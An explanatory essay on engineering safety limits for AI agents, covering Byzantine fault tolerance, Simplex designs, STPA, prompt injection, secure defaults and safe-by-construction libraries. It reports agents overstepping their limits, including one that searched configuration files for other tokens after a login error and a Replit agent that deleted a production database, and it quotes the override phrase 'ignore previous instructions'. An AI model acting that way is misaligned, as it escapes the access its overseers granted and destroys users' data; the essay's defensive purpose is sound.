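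A single traitor among three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, can keep the loyal ones from agreeing on a plan. Suppose one lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". Either of them could be lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Adding a fourth general solves this, because each lieutenant can pass the commander's order on to the other two and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false copy. In general, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. A lieutenant who receives no order retreats, which is a default in the ordinary sense.

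This protection requires many more messages. With four generals and one traitor, the method takes nine messages, where a simple order would take three. With seven generals and two traitors, it takes 156 instead of six, although the generals can combine some of them. Lamport and colleagues say the only way to reduce the number is to assume something about the failures, for instance that a broken computer may go silent but never gives a wrong answer. A designer who can rely on such an assumption should probably use it.

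The method also assumes that most of the components are sound. Taking the majority answer from five copies of a language model doesn't ensure this, because a sentence that fools one copy may well fool all five. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a design for AI agents in critical engineering, points to a similar problem in nuclear plants, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence there is to use different designs.

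Agreement doesn't make a plan good. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a "bad plan", but they did not try to define what a bad plan is.

### Undefined behaviour in C

C seems to have a similar case. If a program divides an integer by zero or reads past the end of an array, the C standard places no requirement on what happens next. Programmers call this undefined behaviour, and the program might crash, carry on with a nonsensical value, or appear to work for years.

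Programmers can list most of the causes, even though nobody can list all the results. An annex to the standard collects about two hundred, but behaviour is also undefined wherever the standard does not define it. Tools can therefore check for many of these errors before they do damage, for instance by testing every array access. A programmer who avoids the errors can rely on the standard again.

Language models have nothing like the C standard's annex of known mistakes. No supplier can promise that a model's output will be correct as long as the input avoids two hundred listed mistakes, because an ordinary request can produce a wrong answer. A designer can guard against the causes of failure in C, but mostly has to limit the effects when using a language model.

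### A simple component behind a complex one

The Simplex design does this by pairing a complex component that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that somebody has verified. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one that has a proof of correctness. The programmer combines them as follows:

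1. A small verified layer lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or change any.
2. When the fast program finishes, the layer goes through the list once to check that it is in order.
3. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the sorting.

The result is correct "for all possible new sorting components", which for Sha include a human who sorts the list by hand. This is the requirement that safe(*f*(*y*)) hold for every *y*, where "safe" means that the list is sorted.

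Most answers are harder to check than a sorted list. During a flight, for example, a computer may have no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. The Simplex design instead checks whether its simple controller could still keep the aircraft stable after the command. If so, the command goes through, even if it's a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should stay within the range that a second controller can handle. That controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

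The unverified component can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients can press a button on a pump to give themselves more morphine, which is lethal in large doses. Nobody can verify how a patient will use the button, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

Engineers now use the same approach for components that learn from data. Where full verification isn't feasible, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it to restrict what the learned component may do. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting it to language-model agents an open question. Part of the difficulty may be finding the simple controller. Doing nothing is often good enough, since a command that never runs can't delete a branch. But an agent that stops halfway through restructuring a database may leave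 it worse off than if it had finished.

### From losses to rules

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other high-risk industries, gives designers who want to bound harm a procedure for deciding which harms matter. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA is based on the premise that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken part. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, identify the hazards that could lead to them, work out which control actions would be unsafe, and write constraints to prevent those actions. An action can be unsafe because the system takes it unnecessarily, takes it at the wrong time, or fails to take it when needed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that a loss can occur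 even when every component works properly.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why, even though there is no attacker and all three tools work.

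The researchers ask who has a stake in the agent's behaviour and what each person values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so another loss is late news of a change. From these losses the researchers derive two rules about the agent's tools:

- No email may contain information that is private from its recipient.
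- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each person attending.

The second rule shows why doing nothing isn't always safe. A separate program should enforce both rules, since an agent might not follow them reliably.

To test the approach, Doshi and colleagues described the system in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. This result covers every output, but only for short sequences in a simplified description of the system. It also depends on somebody having labelled the private information correctly. The researchers consider only agents with a single job, because it is hard to say precisely what "safe" means for an agent that can do anything.

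STPA still produces a list, and analysts can forget a loss just as they can forget a failure. But a list of harms is usually easier to control than a list of failures. An agent can misread a request in endless ways, but if it has three tools, it can act on the world only through those three. If the designer removes the email tool, the agent can't cause harm by email, including harms that nobody had thought of.

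### Lists for language models stay incomplete

The strongest argument that a list of failures will never be complete concerns prompt injection. David C's December 2025 NCSC article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a database command. Developers can eliminate SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. David C concludes that they may never be able to eliminate prompt injection completely, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and can't make that separation.

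Developers can make prompt injection harder by training models to prioritize real instructions, or by marking which text is data. But David C warns against blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. The article advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. This is close to treating the model as a component that can fail in any way, as in the Byzantine generals problem.

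AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for safety rules, each of which names an event, a condition and a response. The researchers first wrote rules by hand, using descriptions of the risks in their tests. For an agent that controls a robot arm, these rules stopped every hazardous task, while the success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. So a list of rules can work very well when its author already knows the dangers.

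The researchers then asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules, giving it a tenth of the dangerous examples and testing the rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of risky code. For the robot arm, the paper reports a recall of 70.96% but also reports that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases. Recall normally means the share of dangerous cases that a rule catches, so the two figures should match, and the true one is unclear. Newer models would probably do better than o1.

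The individual mistakes are more informative than the percentages. When o1 wrote rules to protect important system files, some covered only the files named in the examples. Another rule did not forbid putting a kettle full of wine on a stove, and another banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

One of the handwritten rules avoids this problem by listing the things that may safely get wet, such as houseplants, and stopping the robot from pouring liquid onto anything else. The rule protects laptops as well as objects that nobody considered when writing it. It prevented 96 of the risky scenarios by itself.

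### Will better models solve the problem?

Supporters of the statistical requirement can reply that better models will make the harm rare enough. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes, it does a tenth of the harm in the same work, and users lose no useful features. Better judgment also helps in situations that no rule describes. Anthropic expects the security of its auto mode to improve as its models' judgment does. Some models may already be good at respecting a clear boundary, as Claude Code was in the tests by Qu, Zhang and colleagues.

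Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that even a perfect model cannot resolve some ambiguities, because the answer depends on facts the user never gave. "Clean up old branches" is an example. A better model might detect the ambiguity and ask about it, and the paper cites experiments in which asking for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. This helps with honest requests, but attackers will look for the remaining weaknesses, so a low average error rate is much less reassuring against them.

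Better models may also get more work and more authority. If a model makes a tenth as many mistakes per session but runs in twenty times as many sessions, the total doubles. A better model mainly makes mistakes less frequent, and a limit on what the model can affect reduces the harm from each one, so a designer has good reason to want both.

### A requirement for the deleted branches

For the coding agent, the requirement could be this:

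> Whatever the model outputs, the team can recover, for at least 30 days, every version of its work that was on the shared server when the session began.

The requirement doesn't mention any git command or why the agent might misbehave. It lets the agent delete branches, so the user can still get the tidy repository they asked for. One way to meet it is to have the server keep old versions for 30 days in storage the agent cannot access. The table compares this approach with a filter that blocks git's explicit delete command.

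| How the agent removes the work | Does the filter stop it? | Can the team recover the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Git's explicit delete command | Yes | Yes |
| Pushing "nothing" to the branch's name, which also deletes it | No | Yes |
| A force-push that overwrites the branch | No | Yes |
| A script that contacts the server without using git | No | Yes |
| An administrator's token that can erase the stored versions | No | No |

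The team could add the second, third and fourth rows to the filter, but there might be other cases it hasn't listed. The last row is the no-bypass condition from Wan and colleagues, and a bypass is a realistic concern. In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. The team therefore has to check every credential the agent can reach, including ones that nobody meant to give it. Sandboxing the agent and giving it narrow credentials can keep other credentials out of its reach.

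The requirement covers only one harm. It does not prevent a leaked password, faulty code that the agent adds to a branch, or the afternoon of work that colleagues lose while their branches are missing. It also works only if somebody notices the loss within 30 days.

### A refund to the wrong customer

Some harms are much harder to put into a rule. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to £100. An employee asks it to refund Maria Lopez, and it refunds a different customer with the same name. The agent had permission to issue refunds, the amount was within the limit, and the recipient was a real customer, so the refund was wrong only because the employee meant somebody else.

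Wan and colleagues prove that no gate can avoid this without more information. Suppose a gate cannot distinguish two situations, and an action is safe in only one of them. The chance that the gate allows the action when it is unsafe and the chance that it blocks the action when it is safe must add up to at least 1. If the shop's gate lets through only 1% of these wrong refunds, it must also refuse at least 99% of the right ones.

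The designer can sometimes supply the missing information. NCC Group recommends that the application, not the model, identify the account that an action affects. If Maria Lopez has logged in to request the refund herself, ordinary code can take her customer number from the login, and the model can't send the money to anyone else. This doesn't help when an employee types only a name. In a similar example from Wang, Poskitt and Sun, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Their rule requires the user to confirm the payment unless the recipient is a verified family member. The agent would therefore need confirmation to pay a new colleague called Bob, but if two verified family members have that name, it could pay the wrong one without asking.

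Other harms don't involve a forbidden action. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submission contains the claim that leading experts consider it the best work in its field, and the agent gives it too high a score. The agent was supposed to submit a score, so a rule about its tools would not prevent the error. The researchers define the property that failed: adding text that doesn't affect the correct answer must not change the agent's decision. But to check this, someone must know which text affects the correct answer, which is much of the work of reviewing the paper. They find that defences with firm guarantees about an agent's tools don't guarantee anything about its judgments.

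Strict rules can govern the procedure around an uncertain judgment. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes this for agents that change cloud infrastructure. A gate always enforces the approval procedure, even though the assessment of what a change means is probabilistic.

The shop can also limit a harm that it can't define. It could require that refunds total no more than £500 a day, whatever the model outputs, and that staff have 24 hours to cancel each one. The wrong Maria Lopez might still receive £100, but the shop knows the most it can lose in a day. No such limit exists for the calendar agent's email, because nobody can make colleagues forget a diagnosis they have read. For such cases, David C advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

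## Choosing the settings a tool starts with

The team that lost its branches could write an excellent requirement and still lose its work if the backup that satisfies it is off by default. So a designer also has to decide what a tool does before anyone opens its settings. The classic advice comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which gives eight principles for controlling access to shared computers. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". A program starts with no access, and the designer lists what it may reach. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

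### Forgotten permissions and forgotten prohibitions

Suppose a company wants a new intern to be able to open all of its 500 shared folders except the 40 that hold payroll records. The administrator can list either the 460 permitted folders or the 40 forbidden ones. If the list is complete, either approach gives the intern the same access.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected lists to be incomplete, because in a large system some items never get enough thought. Suppose an administrator lists the folders an intern may open and forgets one. The intern can't open it, complains, and has access by the afternoon. If the administrator instead lists the folders the intern may not open and forgets a payroll folder, the intern can read it. That leak may last for years, because everything appears to work and nobody has a reason to look for the error.

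This reasoning assumes that a refusal does little harm, which isn't always true. *SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024) reviews 148 papers on safe and secure defaults. One, on healthcare, notes that staff must sometimes get around access controls to save a patient's life. Others concern machines that move. A robot on the floor can usually stop when it detects an error, but a drone has to land, fly home or open a parachute. The safe default is the one that leaves the world in an acceptable state, and refusing to act is only the most common example.

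Sometimes nobody can list everything a tool should allow. Web browsers block known dangerous sites instead of allowing only known good ones, because there are too many legitimate sites to list. Nobody can list every acceptable sentence for a language model's input, either. But an agent may have only a dozen tools, so a designer can easily list them and start with most of them off.

Saltzer and Schroeder also write that a safeguard the user can deliberately bypass may prevent nearly all accidents, but they warn against relying on one to stop a systematic attack. For an agent, a default that the user can turn off can protect against the user's mistakes, but it protects against prompt injection only if the model can't turn it off.

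### How many people keep the default

The choice of default matters because not everyone reviews their settings. The best-known evidence comes from outside computing. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when the employer enrolled them by default, and 50% when they had to sign up. In another study, 82% of participants agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when it wasn't, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Most participants seem to have been willing to donate, so the default of not donating didn't match what most of them wanted.

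Across 58 studies with 73,675 participants, making an option the default shifted choices by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*. In a choice between two options, the upper figure is roughly equivalent to an option's share rising from 37% to 63% when it becomes the default. A later analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimated the effect of defaults at 0.58, but it had only 14 observations of them and a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 1.00.

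These averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using a large collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented. For the group that includes defaults, the correction lowered the average from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23, depending on how they handled studies with several results. They called the evidence for that group undecided.

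*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, disputes this reading because the correction assumes that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative results. The same data could appear without them if most nudges do little and a few do a lot. The blog's own method gives an average of 0.37 for the positive results, but an average that leaves out the negative results can't show that a typical nudge works. The post argues more usefully that effects differ too much between studies for a single average to describe them.

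Evidence from software is thinner. *Understanding User Awareness and Behaviors Concerning Encrypted DNS Settings* (2022) tested a browser setting that hides from eavesdroppers which websites a person looks up. Participants saw settings screens from different browsers with the browsers' names removed, and 71.7% kept the preselected option. The share was 75.6% for Firefox's screen but only 50% for Opera's, the only one where the protection was off by default. Many who kept the default assumed it was more secure because it was the default, or didn't know what the setting did. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) found that most participants had left Google's settings unchanged, including ones that record their activity. One feared that a change might break their email.

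Ruohonen is sceptical of the claim, made in some of the reviewed papers, that most people never change a default. Apart from a few surveys and experiments, these papers mostly contain no systematic evidence for it. One study found that 83.2% of students had never changed their passwords, while another found that people often change the settings of their wireless networks. A designer can safely assume that many users will keep the default, but should measure how many in the actual product.

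### Macros in downloaded documents

A macro is a small program inside a document, and for years criminals emailed documents whose macros installed malicious software. Microsoft Office ran these macros only after the reader clicked a button in a yellow bar, so the attacker just had to write a document that persuaded the reader to click it.

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that five Office programs would block macros in files from the internet, which Windows labels with a hidden mark. The new warning has no button to run the macro. To run it, a user has to open the file's properties and remove the block there. Microsoft began the change in April, paused it in early July after complaints from users, and resumed it later that month.

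The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns that used container files (such as disk images and compressed archives) or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Disk images appealed to attackers because Windows put the hidden mark on the image but not on the files inside it. Microsoft closed that gap in November 2022. Attackers then turned to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, and in 2023 Microsoft restricted which files people could open from inside a note.

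Proofpoint's figures don't isolate the effect of the new default. They end before most users had received it, so some attackers must have been responding to the announcement. Microsoft had also begun to disable an older type of macro. The figures count attackers' campaigns rather than infected computers, so they can't show how many people the change protected. They do show that attackers who lose one easy route will look for another, and Microsoft had to keep adjusting its defaults in response.

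### Model files in PyTorch

PyTorch is a library for building and running machine-learning models. Its usual file format can contain code as well as numbers, so loading a model from a stranger could run that person's code. PyTorch already had a restricted mode that accepted only numbers and a short list of approved data types, but developers had to know about it and turn it on. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, made this mode the default.

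This is the list of permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder recommend. When a harmless file contains a type that isn't on the list, the program stops with an error that names the type. The developer can then approve that type or, if they trust the file, turn the restricted mode off by adding a few words to the code. Turning it off is often quicker, but in a program that loads other people's models, it brings back the danger that the mode prevents.

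In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that, in versions before 2.6, attackers could run code even when restricted mode was on. Careful developers who had turned that mode on years earlier were less safe than they thought. Ruohonen quotes a warning that "today's secure default becomes tomorrow's vulnerability". A maker who turns a protection on by default still has to test and repair it.

### Databases in applications written by AI

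Supabase provides databases for web applications, including many that people create by describing what they want to an AI coding product. A visitor's browser often contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page. Access rules in the database therefore have to protect the data, for example by letting each customer read only their own orders. If the rules are off, anyone with the key may be able to read the whole table of orders.

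Supabase turned on access rules by default for tables that a developer created in its visual dashboard, but not for tables created by a written command, which is how coding models usually create them. In 2025 the engineers Matt Palmer and Kody Low scanned 1,645 applications built with the AI coding product Lovable and found that 170, about 10%, exposed data to outsiders.

An application with its access rules turned off works perfectly for its owner, who may not be a programmer or know that access rules exist. If the rules are on but nobody has written any, its tables return nothing and the application is obviously broken. Lovable added a security scan, but Palmer objected that it checked only whether rules existed, not whether they were correct. In 2026 Supabase announced that new tables would no longer be reachable through its public interface until the developer grants access.

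A coding model might weaken this protection in a way Saltzer and Schroeder had no reason to consider. They assumed that someone who is refused access will ask an administrator for it. But when an application shows an empty page, its owner may ask the model to fix it, and the model can do so by writing a rule that admits everyone. A visible error is useful only if whoever responds to it understands why access was refused. The platform should therefore check what a new rule allows, as well as whether one exists.

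### Where agents start

Agents need the same decision for every action they can take. In their survey of 21 agent products in April 2026, Wang and colleagues distinguish three main starting positions:

| Starting position | What the agent may do without asking | Example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Default-open | Anything | Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox |
| Default-partial | Common actions, but not riskier ones | Cursor, which edits files freely but asks before running commands |
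| Default-closed | Nothing beyond a fixed boundary | OpenAI's Codex, which runs in a container without network access |

The survey also classed Claude Code as default-partial, but it predates Anthropic's change to that default in August. Some products mix the positions. OpenClaw, for example, refuses most actions by the agent itself but allows tools that stay inside its sandbox. This can be a good compromise because the agent can work without interruption where its mistakes do little damage.

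Of the 21 products, 16 let users set boundaries on what the agent can reach, 15 can ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 let people write rules for it. None labelled data by how far to trust it or automatically checked each action against the user's original request, two approaches that researchers have studied closely. The counts include any protection a product offers, whether or not it is on when a new user starts the product, so a product could have all three and still be default-open.

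Wang and colleagues give little support for their claim that default-open is the source of every public incident in their collection. If the claim were right, it would be a strong argument for closing the defaults of every agent.

The only incident they name is from July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held the live application's data. Elsewhere in the paper, they trace the deletion to a sandbox whose settings were too broad and let the agent write to production data during development. A badly chosen boundary is a different problem from having no boundary. Replit's agent is also missing from the table in which they classify each product's starting position. They write that Aider is associated with incidents too, but don't describe any.

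Their default-open group also includes Cursor's Auto-Run and a GitHub Copilot CLI setting known as YOLO mode, which both skip approval requests. Users have to choose these modes, so accidents in them are evidence about overrides, not defaults. Nobody can tell whether a product's accidents were unusually frequent without knowing how much work it did. If most people used default-open agents, those agents would be involved in most accidents even if they were no more dangerous than others.

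A fair test would give the same tasks to the same agent with different starting settings. The experiment by Qu and colleagues comes closer to this, and in it the agent that stops to ask overstepped least. But the products differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the default alone.

Replit began to separate development databases from production databases automatically. Even a customer who has never thought about the danger to live data now starts with an agent that works on a separate copy. This protects the live database without requiring the customer to approve every change.

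A tool's default restrictions can also loosen with use. Wang and colleagues found that most products make it easy to widen an agent's permissions during a session, often by clicking "always allow", but rarely help users narrow them again. After a month of such clicks, a default-closed agent may have nearly the same freedom as a default-open one. Designers can prevent some of this by making extra permissions expire when the task ends.

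### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

An application that asks the user before taking dangerous actions has to know which actions are dangerous. The Model Context Protocol lets the author of a tool attach labels for this purpose. The author can indicate that the tool only reads data, that it may destroy something, that repeating a call has no further effect, or that it interacts with the outside world.

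Authors may leave the labels out, so the protocol defines defaults for unlabelled tools. An application should assume that such a tool can change things, may destroy them, may have a further effect if the agent calls it twice, and may contact outside systems. Suppose a server offers one tool that lists branches and another that deletes them, and neither is labelled. An application that follows the protocol will treat both as destructive. The user may get an unnecessary question before the agent lists the branches, but the agent won't be able to delete them without asking just because a label is missing.

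That works when an author is forgetful, but a dishonest author can label a malicious tool as read-only to get an agent to run it, and the protocol has no way to check the label. Its specification therefore calls the labels hints and requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

A label can mislead too, even when the tool's author wrote it honestly. A tool that runs any command the model writes might list files in one call and erase them in the next, and a single label has to cover both. The author may also add a new feature and forget to update the label.

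An application can rely less on a tool's label by giving the tool only the access that the label implies. If a calendar tool is labeled as read-only, the application can give it a credential that can't change the calendar. If the label is wrong and the tool tries to delete an event, it gets an error. The credential doesn't stop the tool from sending the calendar's contents elsewhere, so the application may also need to restrict the tool's network access.

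### A worked choice

Suppose that 1,000 teams adopt a coding agent and its maker has to choose how it starts. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- A serious loss costs a team 200 hours of work.
- With open settings, a team has a 2% chance of a serious loss each year.
- With closed settings, the chance is 0.1%, but delays and refusals cost each team three hours a year.
- With partial settings, the chance is 0.5% and the delays cost one hour.

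An open team can expect to lose 4 hours a year (2% of 200). A closed team loses 0.2 hours to accidents and 3 to delays, or 3.2 in all. A partial team loses 1 hour to accidents and 1 to delays, or 2 in all.

Some teams change the setting. Suppose that 200 teams close an open default, 300 open a closed one, and 200 leave a partial one, half in each direction. The totals for a year are:

| Starting position | Hours lost to accidents | Hours lost to delays | Total |
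|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3,240 | 600 | 3,840 |
| Closed | 1,340 | 2,100 | 3,440 |
| Partial | 1,220 | 1,100 | 2,320 |

To compare the open and closed defaults directly, let *s* be the share of teams whose final setting depends on the default. Here 80% of teams end up open under the open default and 30% under the closed one, so *s* is 0.5. Let *p*ₒ and *p*꜀ be the chances of a loss with open and closed settings, *H* the cost of a loss, and *F* the cost of delays. The closed default saves each team, on average,

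*s*[(*p*ₒ − *p*꜀)*H* − *F*].

With these numbers, that is 0.5 × (3.8 − 3), or 0.4 hours per team. The share *s* affects how much the better default saves but not which default is better. The better default is therefore worth choosing even if few people keep it, so the dispute about the average effect of defaults matters less to this decision than it might seem.

The partial default is clearly better here, but only if the maker has correctly judged which actions are safe enough to allow. It becomes worse than the closed default once the chance of a loss exceeds 1.2%. If the maker has overlooked a common way to lose work, the true chance might be 1.5% instead of the estimated 0.5%. A maker who can't list how a component might fail should be wary of such a low estimate, particularly for a new product with few records.

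### When a closed default backfires

So far, the example assumes that teams who dislike the closed default switch to the ordinary open setting. Some might instead turn off every protection, including ones that the open setting keeps. Suppose this raises their yearly chance of a serious loss to 6%, so that each team loses an average of 12 hours a year instead of 4. If 50 of the 1,000 teams do this, together they lose an extra 400 hours a year, and the closed default no longer has any advantage over the open one.

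Other teams might stop using the agent. If it saves each team a net 40 hours a year, losing ten teams is enough to cancel the same advantage. Those teams may then switch to a competitor's product with weaker protection, in which case the closed default has only moved the danger to another product.

These numbers are also invented, but people do disable or work around protections. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that people will probably refuse to adopt very burdensome protections or will disable them, but give no figures for how often this happens. Ruohonen's review includes papers in which developers made dangerous mistakes while working around a simplified library or introduced vulnerabilities by disabling its security measures. Microsoft's pause in July 2022 shows that even a large company may have to withdraw a new default temporarily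 when it interrupts legitimate work.

Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this in another of their principles, psychological acceptability. Protection should be so easy to use that people apply it correctly out of habit. In one study in Ruohonen's review, participants were happy to use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) when a service set it up at registration, but wouldn't have gone back later to add it. At registration, it was part of something they were already doing.

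A maker who expects complaints can look at which refusals cause them. If most come from one harmless action, such as downloading a standard library from a known site, allowing that action may let the maker keep the rest of the default. When users' needs differ, the maker can ask once during installation, without preselecting an answer. But asking works only if people understand the question, and many participants in the browser study did not know what the setting did.

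### Loosening guides and the Cyber Resilience Act

Many products come with a "hardening guide", which lists the settings a customer should tighten before serious use, and customers who never read it stay exposed. In guidance first published in April 2023 and expanded that October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partner agencies recommend that products start secure instead. The maker should then write a "loosening guide" that explains, in plain language, how to relax each protection and what risk that brings.

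For the coding agent, one entry in such a guide might read:

> If you allow the agent to delete shared branches, it may delete a colleague's work, so it helps to check first that the server keeps old versions. This permission ends with the current session.

Customers who ignore a hardening guide are left with a dangerous product, but if they ignore a loosening guide, the product stays safe, though it may be inconvenient. The customers most likely to read a loosening guide are also the ones about to take the risk. But CISA's guidance is voluntary, and a maker could technically follow it while writing a loosening guide so convenient that everyone uses it on the first day.

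The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Where applicable, the maker must supply the product "with a secure by default configuration" and let the user reset it to its original state. The maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a product tailored to that customer. Security updates should also install automatically where appropriate, with a clear way to opt out.

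The act has been in force since December 2024, but most of its duties start later. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report serious security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The duty on defaults applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from it unless the maker substantially modifies them. A company that breaks the main security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

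The act doesn't cover everything in this section. It largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, and it covers online services mainly when a product needs them to work. The act would probably cover a coding agent that a company sells to run on the customer's machine, but it might not cover one that runs entirely on a website.

The act also does not state which actions an agent may take before it has to ask. The maker has to assess the product's security risks and choose settings that suit them. A maker whose agent starts with permission to take some actions without asking should therefore be able to explain why each of those actions is safe enough, and what limits the damage if that judgment is wrong.

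## Designing languages and libraries so that unsafe code is hard to write by accident

The default in a language or library is what happens when a programmer writes the shortest code that works. In C, the shortest way to read an item from an array doesn't check that the item exists. Programmers who want the check have to write it every time, and forgetting it once in a large program may let an attacker in.

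In *Safe Coding*, a Google technical report, Kern (2025) calls an operation risky if it is safe only when some condition holds. For example, reading an item from an array is safe only if the item's index is within the array, and running a database command is safe only if the command contains no untrusted text. The code that ensures the condition may be in another team's file, so a programmer might have to understand the whole program to be sure the condition holds. Kern proposes putting each risky operation inside a small module that guarantees the condition, and preventing all other code from using the operation directly.

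### Checks that nobody has to remember

These two lines do the same job in C and in Rust, a newer language for the same kind of software:

```
int price = prices[i];      // C
let price = prices[i];      // Rust
```

Suppose `prices` has ten items, numbered 0 to 9, and `i` is 10. The C line reads whatever comes next in memory. The Rust line stops the program with an error, because Rust keeps track of the array's length and compares `i` with it.

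A careful C programmer can write the comparison by hand, but Kern gives an example in which this fails. A function checks that a starting position and an offset are both non-negative, then adds them. It then checks that the sum isn't negative and is less than the array's length. If the starting position is the largest number the machine can store, the sum overflows, and the C standard leaves the result undefined. The compiler may therefore assume that overflow never happens, conclude that the sum can't be negative, and delete the check for a negative sum as redundant. GCC 14.2, a widely used compiler, does this, and the compiled program reads memory far outside the array.

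Stopping the program prevents a break-in, but it isn't always acceptable. An attacker who can trigger the error may be able to take a server offline, and a medical device may have to keep running. Many languages therefore let a server abandon only the faulty request and carry on with the others. Rust also offers a way to ask for an item that might not exist:

```
match prices.get(i) {
    Some(price) => println!("{price}"),
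    None => println!("No such item"),
}
```

If the programmer leaves out the `None` line, the program won't compile. In ACM Queue, Arnold calls such a design a forcing function and compares it to a car that keeps the key locked in the ignition until the driver selects a suitable gear. In his Java example, a program can close a file only through an object it gets by opening the file, so nobody can write code that closes a file before opening it.

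### Types that record where text came from

A bounds check compares two numbers. No such comparison can show whether a database command is safe, because a piece of text carries no record of who wrote it. Kern's solution is to give trusted text a type of its own. (A type is a label, such as "number" or "text", that determines what a program may do with a value.)

```
db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = " + typed)     // rejected
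db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", typed)     // accepted
```

Here `typed` is whatever a visitor entered. The protection has three parts:

1. The library defines a type for trusted commands, and the only way to make one is from text that appears in the program's own source code.
2. The query function accepts only that type as its command.
3. Joining a visitor's text to a command produces ordinary text, so the first line doesn't compile.

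The question mark in the second line is a placeholder for the visitor's text, which reaches the database separately and can't change what the command does. The programmer doesn't need to know about injection attacks, because the code that compiles is the code a security expert would have recommended.

Websites that display what visitors write can be vulnerable to cross-site scripting (XSS). An attacker posts a comment containing a script, and the site sends it to other visitors' browsers, which run it. A page-building library can prevent this by converting the characters that would start a script into harmless symbols, and by accepting visitors' text only through that conversion.

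### Functions with no insecure options

Encryption libraries often ask the programmer to choose an algorithm, a mode, a key length and several other values, many of which are insecure. A library can make these choices itself, but the shortness of the resulting code doesn't show whether it made them well. These lines encrypt a message with two Python libraries:

```
AES.new(key).encrypt(message)          # PyCrypto
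SecretBox(key).encrypt(message)        # PyNaCl
```

Encrypting a message looks equally simple in the Python libraries PyCrypto and PyNaCl, but PyCrypto by default encrypts each 16-byte block separately and in the same way. Identical blocks then look identical after encryption, so an eavesdropper can see when part of a message repeats. PyNaCl adds a fresh random value to each message and doesn't offer the weaker mode.

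### A marked region for risky code

Graphics drivers and some other programs have to do things that no compiler can check. Rust allows this inside a block marked `unsafe`:

```
fn first(items: &[i32]) -> Option<i32> {
    if items.is_empty() { return None; }
    // The line above guarantees that item 0 exists.
    Some(unsafe { *items.get_unchecked(0) })
}
```

The `unsafe` block permits a few extra operations, here reading an item without a bounds check, while most of Rust's other checks stay on. Callers can't misuse `first`, whatever list they supply. A reviewer can find every such block in a large program by searching for `unsafe`.

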